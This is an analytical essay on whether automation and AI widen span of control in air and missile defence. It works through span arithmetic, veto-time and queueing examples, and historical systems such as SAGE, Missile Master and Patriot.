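# Span of Control in Air and Missile Defence: What Automation Did and Whether AI Can Extend It

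## Span of control in air defence, and the claim about AI

Span of control is the number of people or units that one superior directs. The phrase comes from the study of organisations, and soldiers use it because a commander with too many subordinates cannot attend properly to any of them. In air and missile defence, which mostly means shooting down aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets, it also refers to how many objects in the sky and weapons on the ground one crew can oversee at once. Air defenders gave parts of this work to computers early, so their experience is an obvious precedent for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into military command.

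*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) appeals to the precedent of automation in one sentence. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the policy guide in January 2024 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that works on technology and national competitiveness. It says that AI is no panacea but can "considerably reduce issues surrounding span of control, much as automation does" in integrated air and missile defence. The phrase "span of control" appears nowhere else in the guide. A footnote cites *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, without a page number. The guide gives no measurements, such as the number of aircraft per operator before and after automation, error rates or comparisons of crews.

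That is normal for a document intended as a primer for policymakers. It draws on three workshops held in London and Washington between November 2022 and February 2023, a review of existing literature and conversations with experts. Still, the comparison is an assertion by well-informed people, and the evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere.

An integrated air defence links sensors, weapons and command posts so that they work as one system against aircraft, drones and missiles. A linked command post has to deal with everything that any of its sensors can see, while a gunner working alone deals only with one patch of sky. Attackers can exploit this with a saturation raid, in which they launch more missiles than the defenders can engage, and the U.S. Army (2020) expects such raids in its field manual on air and missile defence. In RUSI's *Requirements for the Command and Control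 of the UK's Ground-Based Air Defence*, Watling and Kaushal add that the threats in a raid now differ more from one another. Older weapons flew either low to hide or high and fast, and designers could build a defence around one type. Defenders facing a mixed salvo must match the right interceptor to each of many objects at once, so how long a defence can last increasingly depends on how efficiently it is commanded. Watling and Kaushal also find that Britain has too few air defence command posts for the formations it hopes to field, and very few career specialists to staff them.

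### Two kinds of span

Command span is the number of subordinates or units that answer directly to one commander. *FM-44-15-1*, the U.S. Army's 1987 manual for its Patriot surface-to-air missile, normally gives a battalion six firing batteries, so a Patriot battalion commander then had a command span of six, counting only the units that fire. Supervisory span is the number of tracks, weapons or engagements that one person or crew oversees at a time. A track is the system's running record of one airborne object's position, course, speed and assessed identity.

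Command span and supervisory span can move in opposite directions. Suppose six people plot aircraft by hand under one officer, and a computer then takes over enough of the plotting for two people to do the job. The officer's command span falls from six to two, but if the number of aircraft stays the same, each remaining plotter's supervisory span triples. Whether this eases the span-of-control problem for anyone depends on whether two people with a computer do the work as well as six did by hand.

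Kaushal and colleagues predict fewer "issues surrounding" span, which is a claim about the problems span causes rather than its size. Proof that one operator now watches more tracks would not be enough to support this prediction, because the problems start when the span grows. Crews would also have to perform at least as well with the larger number of tracks.

The guide does not separate the two senses of span. One of its examples is plainly about supervisory span: OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, seeks to let each small infantry team control up to 250 uncrewed vehicles. But the sentence directly after the claim is about smaller headquarters staffs. Kaushal and colleagues also warn that fewer operators need not mean a smaller force, since somebody has to repair and supply the machines. Some of those people may well report to the commander whose operators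 were cut.

At least one post fits neither sense neatly. *Air Defense Artillery Fire Control Officers integrate air defense in Europe* (Duvall, 2018) describes an Army officer who manages the fire units of several Patriot battalions. Those battalions have their own commanders, so the officer's span consists of other people's engagements. After friendly-fire losses in the 2003 Iraq war, the Army added this post to an already heavily automated system to put human judgement back into the decisions.

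### One engagement, step by step

When a single cruise missile flies towards an air base defended by a Patriot battery, doctrine divides the response into stages. There are eight if authorisation to fire is counted separately: detect, track, identify, rank the threat, assign a weapon, authorise, fire and assess.

A radar first detects an object of possible military interest. The battery's own radar faces one sector of the sky, so the first detection may come from a different sensor, such as a radar aircraft that reports to the higher air command. The U.S. Air Force's crew manual for the centres that run an air battle assigns this work to an air surveillance officer and surveillance technicians, who are separate from the weapons directors. The object's successive positions on radar then form a track. The battery follows the tracks in its own sector, while the battalion command post combines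 them with tracks from other units into a shared air picture.

The next step is identification, which means deciding whether the object is friendly or hostile. It includes classification (this is a cruise missile and not an airliner) and discrimination (this is a real missile and not a decoy). Some of the evidence is physical, such as the coded reply a friendly aircraft's transponder sends when a radar interrogates it. Other evidence is behavioural. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes and heights counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nobody can identify it by other means. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine shared by all the American services, the area air defence commander sets the identification policy for the whole theatre, with the joint force commander's approval. Tactical units normally apply it.

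Defenders rank a threat by working out what the incoming missile is heading for, where it will strike and when. They assign a weapon by choosing a unit, a launcher and an interceptor, and a sensor to guide the shot if one is needed. If several batteries can reach the incoming missile, the battalion command post is best placed to choose among them because it sees them all. The battery can still choose the launcher.

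Engagement authority is the right to order fire on a target. It starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defence commander, who may delegate it further to regional or sector commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish engagement authority from commit authority, which allows a post to order a battery to track and target an object but not to fire on it. Even where one post holds both, the two decisions remain separate. The U.S. Army refers to the line of commanders who can authorise an engagement as the "kill chain", and its manual calls for delegating engagement authority to the lowest level possible.

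A commander can also give permission in advance. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander who moves from "hold" to "tight" can oversee many more engagements without any help from a computer.

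The battery fires, and its radar supports the missile in flight. The crew then assesses the result and decides whether to shoot again. If there is enough time, they can fire one missile and launch a second only if the first misses. Otherwise, they may launch two almost together. Some shorter-range weapons move to the next target without waiting to see what happened to the last. A saturation raid therefore adds engagements to the queue and can also leave the crew too little time to assess each result.

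The division of labour among the levels can change. The U.S. Army describes its brigades and the command above them as mainly planning headquarters, and its battalions and batteries as the organisations that fight. With the Army's newer command network, IBCS, the higher headquarters can also control radars directly, and their commanders may receive engagement authority when the situation requires it. The network could therefore widen a brigade headquarters' supervisory span without changing the number of battalions under it.

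### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine cannot fire until that person approves, and on the loop when the machine will fire unless that person stops it. Patriot can work either way, depending on the mode its crew selects. The same crew can in principle supervise many more engagements on the loop, because it has to act only on those it wants to stop instead of approving every one. However, an engagement that nobody noticed will also go ahead.

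Not all writers use the terms this way. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) use "in the loop" to mean that the user can start or stop the automation at will, and "on the loop" to mean that the user controls only the planning of what the machine will do.

Either term describes only one step at a time. Patriot and Aegis, the U.S. Navy's ship-borne air defence system, can identify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that this reduces workload and speeds up identification when the sky is crowded, and they describe the function as having "no man in the loop". They also warn of mistaken identity, fire on friendly or civilian aircraft, and enemy aircraft that escape because the software has marked them as friends. A crew may therefore be in the loop for firing and out of it for identification. The operator who approves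 a shot at a hostile track has made a decision, but if the label "hostile" came from software, the most important part of that decision was complete before the operator acted.

### Automation, AI and the guide's own terms

Automation means a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do. In air defence, the machine mostly follows rules that people fixed in advance. Identification can work this way. American doctrine uses a logic tree, the identification matrix, to sort tracks into categories such as friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown. A programmer can turn this kind of tree into software, and an officer can read it before the battle and know how it will label a given track.

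AI here means software that learns from data or generates plans, as distinct from such fixed rules. Kaushal and colleagues mention machine learning that filters out false alarms when microphones listen for drones. The software learns from examples, not from a written rule, how to tell a drone from background noise. Such software can also fail in unfamiliar ways. Kaushal and colleagues cite experiments in which a few stickers on a road sign caused the vision software used in cars to misread it, and they expect that opponents will still be able to deceive AI in ways that would not deceive a person. Knowing when to distrust fixed rules does not teach an operator when to distrust a learned classifier. The comparison therefore has a gap, because it uses evidence about fixed-rule software to make a prediction about AI.

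The guide also distinguishes human-machine collaboration from human-machine teaming. Collaboration is for thinking tasks, especially decisions. Teaming covers a wider range of tasks in physical space, and Kaushal and colleagues define it by a feedback loop in which person and machine each change what the other does. Their example is a drone whose operator limits where it may go and what it may do. The drone classifies targets by itself, and its results alter the operator's next decision. They contrast this with artillery, where the gunner knows what the gun will do and the gun produces no information that the gunner must take into account. By that test, an air defence system that labels tracks is closer to the drone than to the gun. The guide distinguishes both collaboration and teaming from full autonomy, in which people design and start a system and then do not intervene.

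The sentence about span is in a passage covering both collaboration and teaming, so it could refer to a staff officer's planning aid or to a missile battery. The guide comes closest to explaining how automation helps in a later chapter on training. It counts Aegis crews among the military's more experienced users of automation because they set parameters for a system instead of controlling it directly, compare its output with their commander's judgement, and decide how much autonomy to allow it. If that is the mechanism, the crew gains span by adjusting settings instead of handling objects one by one, and a single wrong setting can affect every track it applies to.

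Three questions need evidence. First, did automation let air defence crews oversee more tracks and weapons, and did they do it as well as before? Second, can AI extend that change, either to judgements in the air battle that fixed rules handle badly or to headquarters that do not track missiles? Third, how much time, attention and trained staff does human oversight take, and how many friendly aircraft are lost when it fails?

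## What the arithmetic of span predicts

### How many subordinates

Soldiers had rules of thumb for command span long before anyone tried to calculate one. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that a person can effectively handle "three to six other brains". *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted the passage. Hamilton based the range on how much of a chief's day his subordinates would fill. Two experienced heads of branches would consult him too seldom to fill it, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. He put the number nearer three at the top of an organisation, where each subordinate carries more responsibility, and nearer six at the bottom. As a warning, he described a politician who took over munitions, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork.

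In the same volume V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to prove the rule by counting relationships. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has two relationships when he deals with each of them alone. Graicunas adds two "direct group" relationships, Tom with Dick when Harry is present and Tom with Harry when Dick is present, because people behave differently in company. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick are two "cross" relationships, for a total of six.

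For n subordinates there are n single relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships. Each subordinate can also face the boss in the company of any combination of the other n − 1, which gives n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. The sum is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

which comes to 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. A fifth subordinate therefore adds 25% to the number of hands and 127% to the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that, outside routine work, nobody should directly supervise more than five people, and most probably only four.

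The count is correct, but the limit does not follow from it. Graicunas assumes that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are the numbers his formulas give for four subordinates. He cites psychologists' finding that most people can repeat back only about six digits, but remembering digits is not much like supervising people. He also chose the most inclusive way of counting. If each pair and each group counts only once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships and six produce 78.

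In *Span of Control*, a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, Rogers (1972) objects that Graicunas ignores how often each relationship comes up and how much it matters. Rogers cites a 1951 American Management Association survey in which more than half of 100 large companies had nine or more executives reporting to the president. One president had 24, for which the formula gives about 201 million relationships. The survey counted reporting lines and did not test how well these presidents managed, but nobody could do the job if every relationship in the formula needed attention.

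Narrow spans also cause delay. They require more levels, so any matter between two people must go up to a common superior and come back down as an order, and in air defence the missile keeps flying in the meantime. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon pairs the rule of narrow spans with an equally plausible but conflicting one, that an organisation should have as few levels as possible. He imagines a small health department whose eleven employees all report to one officer. A consultant could recommend adding a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve him or, if those posts already existed, abolishing them to cut delay, and the theory gives no basis for choosing. Simon also complains that advocates of narrow spans had proposed three, five and even eleven as the right number without explaining how they got it.

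Graicunas allowed that the relationships he counted multiply only where subordinates' work interlocks. A British infantry division commander in the First World War managed six subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. A Patriot battalion commander with six batteries is in a similar position as long as each battery defends its own sector. Once two batteries can reach the same missile, someone has to make sure they don't both fire at it or each leave it to the other. Linking more sensors and launchers creates more of these overlaps, and software that assigns targets can take over some of the resulting coordination. So automation could plausibly widen command span, though we can't calculate by how much from Graicunas's formula.

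### How many machines

Hamilton's reckoning in hours suits supervisory span better than Graicunas's relationships do, and robotics researchers arrived at something close to it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate simultaneously. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it as their measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back up to that level. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the relation as

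fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the operator can attend to four other robots while the first one runs alone, so fan-out is 5. This holds only if the robots are alike and work independently of each other. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers interpret neglect tolerance in many ways and have no agreed set of measures, so comparing results between studies is risky.

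The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add wait time, which has two main sources. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed the problem. Their revised version is

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each 15-second interaction also involves 15 seconds of waiting, fan-out drops from 5 to 3. The formula arguably overstates the effect of queues, because it counts waiting time as lost even though the operator spends it usefully on another vehicle. But Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a conservative upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone can control.

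They tried it on data from a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four types of decision support the operator had. Delays from problems that nobody had noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 for queues. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even with the most automated type, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each type, so the percentages are rough.

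### A raid, worked through

Fan-out fits drones better than it fits incoming missiles. A drone needs its operator's help repeatedly, and engineers can lengthen the time it works alone, whereas a hostile track needs a decision by a deadline that depends mostly on the attacker. For a raid, a more useful measure is the share of the available time that human decisions take up.

Suppose 30 tracks appear over 300 seconds and each needs 20 seconds of human decision. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. The raid contains 600 seconds of work, so two operators can handle it only if neither ever pauses. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, and by that standard the raid needs a third operator.

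Suppose that software settles 24 of the tracks and that an operator spends 3 seconds checking each of those. The checks take 72 seconds and the remaining six tracks take 120 seconds, at 20 seconds each. The total of 192 seconds keeps one operator busy 64% of the time. Average human work per track has fallen from 20 seconds to 6.4, so supervisory span has grown about threefold. At 70% busy, one person could handle 32 tracks, compared with 10 by hand.

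Kaushal and colleagues attribute this effect to automation, and the arithmetic shows that it is quite possible. For the crew to perform as well as before, three seconds must be long enough to catch the software's mistakes, or the software must make very few.

The human work that remains limits how much automation can increase span. Let h be the fraction of the original human work that people must still do. A raid that took W seconds of human work now takes hW, so the same operator can handle at most 1/h times as many tracks with the same workload. In the example, h is 192/600, or 0.32, and 1/h is 3.1. Faster software would not raise this limit, because it depends only on human time. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. It limits how much a program can gain from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. If the checks disappeared, h would be 0.2 and span could grow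 fivefold. If a rule required 10 seconds of human approval for every track, h could not fall below 0.5, and software could at most double the span.

AI would have to lower h further to extend span beyond what fixed-rule automation achieves. If a learned classifier could settle three of the six remaining tracks, with the same 3-second check, the work would fall to 141 seconds and span would be 4.3 times the manual figure. But if crews found the learned system harder to predict and took 6 seconds to check each of its 27 answers, the work would rise to 222 seconds, more than with the older software. Whether AI extends span therefore depends as much on checking time as on how many tracks it can settle.

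A more serious difficulty is that software usually settles the easy tracks first, so the average of 20 seconds overstates the time saved. If the 24 easy tracks took 15 seconds each by hand and the six hard ones took 40, the manual total is still 600 seconds. After automation, the hard tracks alone take 240 seconds, and the checks bring the total to 312. One operator cannot finish in time, even though the software settles as many tracks as before.

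| How one operator handles 30 tracks in 300 seconds (illustrative) | Human work | Share of time busy | Span compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 20 s each | 600 s | 200% | 1 |
| Software settles 24 with 3 s checks; 6 take 20 s | 192 s | 64% | 3.1 |
| Software settles 27 with 3 s checks; 3 take 20 s | 141 s | 47% | 4.3 |
| Software settles 27 with 6 s checks; 3 take 20 s | 222 s | 74% | 2.7 |
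| Software settles 24 with 3 s checks; 6 take 40 s | 312 s | 104% | 1.9 |

### Ten seconds for each veto

A crew can avoid some of this by moving from in the loop to on the loop, where nobody has to approve every shot. But someone still has to look at every shot to know which ones to stop. If the machine begins 30 engagements in 300 seconds, a single supervisor has 10 seconds to decide whether to veto each one, or 7 seconds if the supervisor is to be busy no more than 70% of the time.

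A longer veto window helps less than it seems to, because it does not increase the average time the supervisor has for each engagement. If a new engagement begins every 10 seconds and each has a 30-second window, three windows are open at any moment, but the supervisor still has an average of 10 seconds per engagement. If a proper judgement takes 20 seconds, the supervisor can either judge half of the 30 engagements properly and let the rest proceed, or glance at all 30. The display would show one person overseeing 30 engagements in both cases, but it seems wrong to call that a span of 30 if the person could not have stopped the wrong shot.

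### Hard cases that arrive together

All of these figures assume that the work is spread evenly over five minutes. The operator who is 64% busy has six tracks to settle by hand, at 20 seconds each. If all six appear at once and each needs an answer within 60 seconds, the operator can settle only three in time, even if somebody else does all the checks. The average load is the same as if the tracks had arrived evenly. Two operators could settle all six in time, but the average load gives no reason to add the second.

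Random arrivals are enough to cause queues. In the simplest queueing model, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the average job length multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the operator is busy. The average wait is about 1.8 job lengths when the operator is busy 64% of the time, and nine when the operator is busy 90% of the time. A five-minute raid is too short for these long-run averages to hold exactly, but the steep rise explains why jobs can already face long waits when an operator still has 10% of the time free.

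An attacker planning a saturation raid will time the arrivals deliberately. Hard cases may also come in groups because they share a cause. Within the same minute, a new type of decoy or a failed data link could turn many tracks into cases that software can't settle. Cummings and Mitchell saw something similar on a small scale. In the condition where queueing was worst, most of the waiting came from a few large queues that formed late in the session, when several difficult replanning jobs arrived at once. Those operators had software that warned them of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

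A commander should choose the crew for the most demanding minute of the raid. Automation that removes the easy work may leave that minute almost as demanding, while making the rest of the watch look manageable with fewer people.

### A simulation without operators

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School applied this kind of time budget to the whole engagement sequence in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*. They divided the response to one incoming threat into 17 decisions, from collecting data to authorising a second shot, and added the actions of radars, networks and weapons. They then calculated how much time defenders would have against each of three threats: 58.65 minutes for a WZ-8 drone, 9.72 minutes for a DF-21D missile and 1.51 minutes for a DF-17 hypersonic missile.

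They had no data on how long real crews take to make each decision, so they divided the drone's 58.65 minutes by 17 and used the result, about 3.45 minutes, as the time a person takes without automation. For full automation, they divided the DF-17's 1.51 minutes by 17, which gives about 5 seconds. They took the times for partial automation from a curve of their own. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, with small random variations in the timings.

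The manual crew beat the drone every time, and full automation beat the DF-17 in 835 runs out of 1,000. These results provide little evidence about people or machines, because Jones and colleagues set the speed of both by dividing up the time that the threat allowed. Their finding that the "observe" phase has the strongest effect on total time also provides little evidence, because that phase contains seven of the 17 decisions, and in the fully automated case they gave all 17 the same length.

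For the DF-21D scenario, Jones and colleagues rated the risk of handing each decision to a machine and automated the riskier ones less. With those settings, the missile got through in all 1,000 runs. When they raised the level of automation for six decisions, the defence succeeded every time, in an average of 8.08 minutes. The six included checking whether friendly forces were close by and choosing how to attack, the two decisions they had rated as high risk. Before the change, a person made or approved five of the six. Afterwards, the machine would either give someone a limited time to veto its action or act without waiting. The h they considered safe was too large for a ten-minute flight, and they got under the ceiling by accepting a smaller one. They conclude that defenders will probably have to tolerate more risk.

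Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the faster process makes mistakes, which the simulation cannot represent. Every detection succeeds and every interceptor destroys its target. Nobody misidentifies a friendly aircraft, misses a warning or approves a bad recommendation out of habit. Automation changes only the speed, so more automation can never make the outcome worse. The simulation also contains no working AI. Jones and colleagues matched each decision to a technique on paper, and for several decisions, such as issuing the order, they propose only a procedure that runs when an earlier step triggers it.

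The simulation also does not measure supervisory span, because it has only one threat in the air at a time. It can show that a crew might finish one engagement sooner, which would leave more time for the next, but not what happens when 30 threats need the same operator's attention at once. Jones and colleagues recommend simulating multiple threats and replacing their assumed human timings with real ones.

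## What automation did in deployed air defence systems

Deployed systems can supply some of what that simulation lacked, because real crews ran them and the U.S. Army published how many batteries some of its command posts could direct. Machines took over aiming first, then plotting and passing information, and much later, in some modes, the decision to fire.

### From gun directors to SAGE

In the Second World War, American anti-aircraft crews used gun directors, early computers connected to radars and range finders. *Vigilant and Invincible* (Moeller, 1995), a history of the U.S. Army's home air defences, explains that a director predicted where a target would be if it held its course and continuously sent aiming data to the guns. Crews could then hit aircraft they couldn't see. The method worked best against the V-1, a German flying bomb that could not manoeuvre, and less well against pilots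 who turned or dived.

A gun director did the calculations for one battery but did not help the people who had to track aircraft across the whole sky. This work took many people, including one and a half million American volunteers who watched for enemy aircraft during the war. Information could also fail to reach the people who needed it. Radar detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941, but as Moeller notes, administrative failures wasted the warning.

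The U.S. Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to handle this second kind of work. SAGE was a network of computer centres that came into service in the late 1950s, each responsible for one sector of North American airspace. The Grand Forks sector alone covered three states and a Canadian province. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), SAGE replaced manual methods for observing, plotting, transmitting information and assigning targets to weapons.

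People still made the judgements in SAGE. *SAGE Talk Transcript* follows an imagined surprise attack through one centre. The computer turns radar reports into tracks on the operators' screens. Tracking operators monitor the traffic and pass unidentified tracks to an identification section, whose operators decide that they are hostile. An alarm then sounds in the weapons section, where two senior officers assess the threat. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at consoles connected to a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. So SAGE removed the plotting board but still needed a large crew. A manual centre would probably have needed more people to cover the same airspace, but this is hard to prove because the two kinds of centre did not handle the same traffic.

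### Twenty-four batteries and sixteen consoles

The Army had a separate problem coordinating its Nike missile batteries, which it placed around American cities and bases from the 1950s. Each battery used one radar to track the target, another to track the missile and a computer on the ground to compare the two, so it could fight only one target at a time. When many batteries defended a city, someone had to divide the attacking aircraft among them.

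Missile Master, which entered service in 1957, was the Army's first electronic system for doing this. *Air Defense Artillery Control Systems*, a chapter of the Army's air defence digest, credits one post with directing 24 batteries of Nike Hercules, the longer-range Nike, against about 50 targets. FAS's *AN/FSG-l Missile Master* (1999) gives 24 targets. Both figures can be right if the post could display about 50 tracks while its 24 batteries engaged one target each. In that case, by the definition used here, its supervisory span would be about 50 in tracks and 24 in engagements.

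The equipment list in the Army's digest gives some idea of who sat in that room. Ten consoles produced the air picture. Two received radar data and entered new tracks, six kept the tracks up to date, and two measured height. Three weapons consoles each controlled eight batteries. The commander and the operations officer each had a console that showed the same picture but could not send orders directly to a battery.

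The last console was for the "friendly protector". It had a HOLD FIRE button for each battery, which the protector pressed if the screen showed that the battery was tracking a friendly aircraft. Stopping mistaken engagements was the protector's only task in Missile Master. The fire control officer whom the Army added to Patriot after 2003 did not have an identical job, but in both cases the Army created an extra post for human oversight.

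Missile Master sent data between the command post and the batteries automatically, without voice messages. FAS still describes it as "labor-intensive" and says it eventually had more capacity than it needed. The long range of Nike Hercules eased the span of control problem because fewer batteries could cover the same area, leaving fewer to coordinate.

The Army built a smaller system, BIRDIE, for medium and small defences. One version had a computer and could coordinate up to 16 Nike Hercules batteries. A similar version without the computer could coordinate two. This is about as close as the historical record comes to a comparison with and without automation. It does not show that the computer multiplied span by eight, because the Army gave the simpler version to places with few batteries, so its designers had no reason to aim higher. The capacity of the larger version also depended on the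 weapon. After modification for Hawk, a missile for use against lower-flying aircraft, it could coordinate eight batteries instead of 16.

Missile Monitor served armies in the field, and its group-level centre could direct more than 30 batteries against more than 150 targets. Commanders could also change who held that span. In the "normal" method, the group centre sent orders through the battalion posts, which only monitored them. In the "sector" method, each battalion gave orders to its own batteries while the group still supplied the air picture. In the "independent" method, the battalion supplied the air picture as well. A group commander could therefore go from directing 30 batteries to directing none without replacing any equipment or changing how many battalions answered to the group.

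| Command post | Batteries it could direct | Tracks or targets | Consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Master | 24 Nike Hercules | About 50 | 16 |
| BIRDIE with computer | 16 Nike Hercules or 8 Hawk | About 30, plus 16 reports from batteries | Not stated |
| BIRDIE without computer | 2 Nike Hercules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Missile Monitor, group level | More than 30, Nike Hercules and Hawk | More than 150 | 8 for tracking and height, plus weapons consoles |
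| Patriot, battalion level | Normally 6 Patriot | Not stated | 2 |

All of these figures are design capacities, the most that the equipment could handle. They don't measure how well a crew coped with 150 targets compared with 50.

### Patriot's two modes

The best account of automation in an air defence system is of Patriot, which replaced both Nike Hercules and Hawk in the U.S. Army. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, served as an air defence officer on the older missiles and then studied Patriot from the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but the operator decides whether to fire ("in the loop"). In automatic mode, the operator only supervises ("on the loop"). The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

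Semi-automatic mode was only a little more automated than Hawk, and Hawley places it on the "main line" of air defence development. Automatic mode was a much larger step. Hawley found it so different that he asked one of the contractor's engineers where its logic had come from, and the engineer said the designers had adapted it from Safeguard.

Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles. It was nearly autonomous. Once somebody gave permission to begin, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly would be up there, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error.

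Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where it may have to tell hostile aircraft from friendly fighters and civilian traffic, so mistakes in classifying and identifying tracks are much more likely. In early studies, Hawley and his colleagues found the automatic logic too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. Hawley says the mode was included because Safeguard had made it available and planners could imagine Cold War emergencies that might call for it.

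Hawley's main criticism is that operators could do little once automatic mode was on. It had few "decision leverage points", where the crew could influence the system's logic during an engagement. With such points, a crew might instruct the system to request approval before firing in one sector, or to hold fire on any track whose classification had changed in the past few seconds. (Hawley does not list these examples.) Without them, the operator mostly has to choose between approving every shot and watching for shots to veto. That is a poor way to widen supervisory span, because the useful gains come from giving the easy tracks to the machine while people keep the hard ones.

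Automatic mode came into use anyway. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage tactical ballistic missiles, which have a shorter range than the ones Safeguard was meant for. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. He argues that the Army became overconfident after the war and relied on the mode without good reason. The Army also used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft.

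Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he argued against reliance on automatic mode in 1992 and, by his account, nobody listened. The Safeguard connection also depends on one conversation with one engineer. Hawley is not opposed to automation, however. He defends near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack, where he thinks an operator who trusts the machine too little could also do harm by holding it back.

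### Why ballistic missiles force the issue

Defenders have more time to respond to an aircraft than to a ballistic missile, but usually more doubt about it. The German V-2 of 1944 reached 3,500 miles per hour and took five minutes to get from the Netherlands to London. At that top speed, an object covers 100 miles in 1.7 minutes, while a bomber flying at 600 miles per hour takes ten. The computer in the larger version of BIRDIE, built well over a decade after the V-2 to defend against bombers, could track targets only up to 2,250 knots, or about 2,600 miles per hour.

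Defenders must complete every step of an engagement, including the interceptor's flight, in the time available, and faster computers do not help a person read a screen faster. Hawley concludes that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to participate directly in their details, and that semi-automatic mode does not give the crew enough help.

Delegation is also easier to justify against ballistic missiles. A real ballistic missile follows an arc that no airliner or fighter flies, so the crew gains less by checking whose it is. With an aircraft, they might learn from another post that a friendly pilot has a broken transponder or has strayed from a safe route. Delegation is therefore best justified against targets that are both fast and distinctive. But Patriot has to deal with ballistic missiles and aircraft at the same time and in the same sky, and a track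 that looks like a missile may not be one.

Air defence is therefore a narrow precedent. Air defenders accepted automatic fire because they had only a few minutes' warning and were firing at a class of targets whose flight paths partly identify them. Neither reason applies to a headquarters that wants to plan an operation with a smaller staff.

### Rules set beforehand

Aegis, a ship-borne system, gives its crew more choice about where to apply automation. Commanders can set rules for particular kinds of threat before a fight. Scharre's *Army of None*, which the RUSI guide cites for its claim about span, describes how crews write these rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and turn them on and off as circumstances change. A captain might allow automatic fire at objects that approach from the open sea at the height and speed of an anti-ship missile, but require human approval for everything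 else.

The captain and crew make part of the judgement hours or days before the raid, when they can discuss and test it. During the raid, they spend their time on the tracks that the rules leave to them. Hawley found that Patriot lacked this kind of selective delegation, which is a plausible way for a small crew to oversee many engagements without handing all of them to the automation.

The contrast has limits. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic feature "mostly" all-or-none, and by 2003 its batteries had an automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles, so crews could at least handle those separately from aircraft. Rules written beforehand also depend on how well their writers predict what will appear. If a friendly aircraft fits the description of a threat, the crew again has only a few seconds to notice and intervene. Preset rules raise span by moving human work to a quieter time. If a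 crew moves too little of that work, or does it badly, the problems will emerge during the raid.

### Fewer people, or more weapons?

Judged by the number of consoles, Patriot's command post looks like a clear success for automation. According to the U.S. Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the battalion's control centre has two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for an assistant, with a panel between them that shows the status of every battery. Missile Master had 16 consoles. The ten that produced tracks have no counterpart in the Patriot post, because the radar and computer at each battery now detect, classify, identify and track targets, and do so faster than six people could update tracks by hand.

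Missile Master had 1.5 batteries per console, and a Patriot battalion with six batteries has three. The ratio therefore doubled, which is a noticeably smaller change than the drop from 16 chairs to two suggests. This measure is crude. A Patriot battery is more capable than a Nike battery, so firepower per seat has more than doubled. But the ratio also leaves out the surveillance staff at the Air Force centres that now do some of the track-making and send Patriot battalions their wider air picture.

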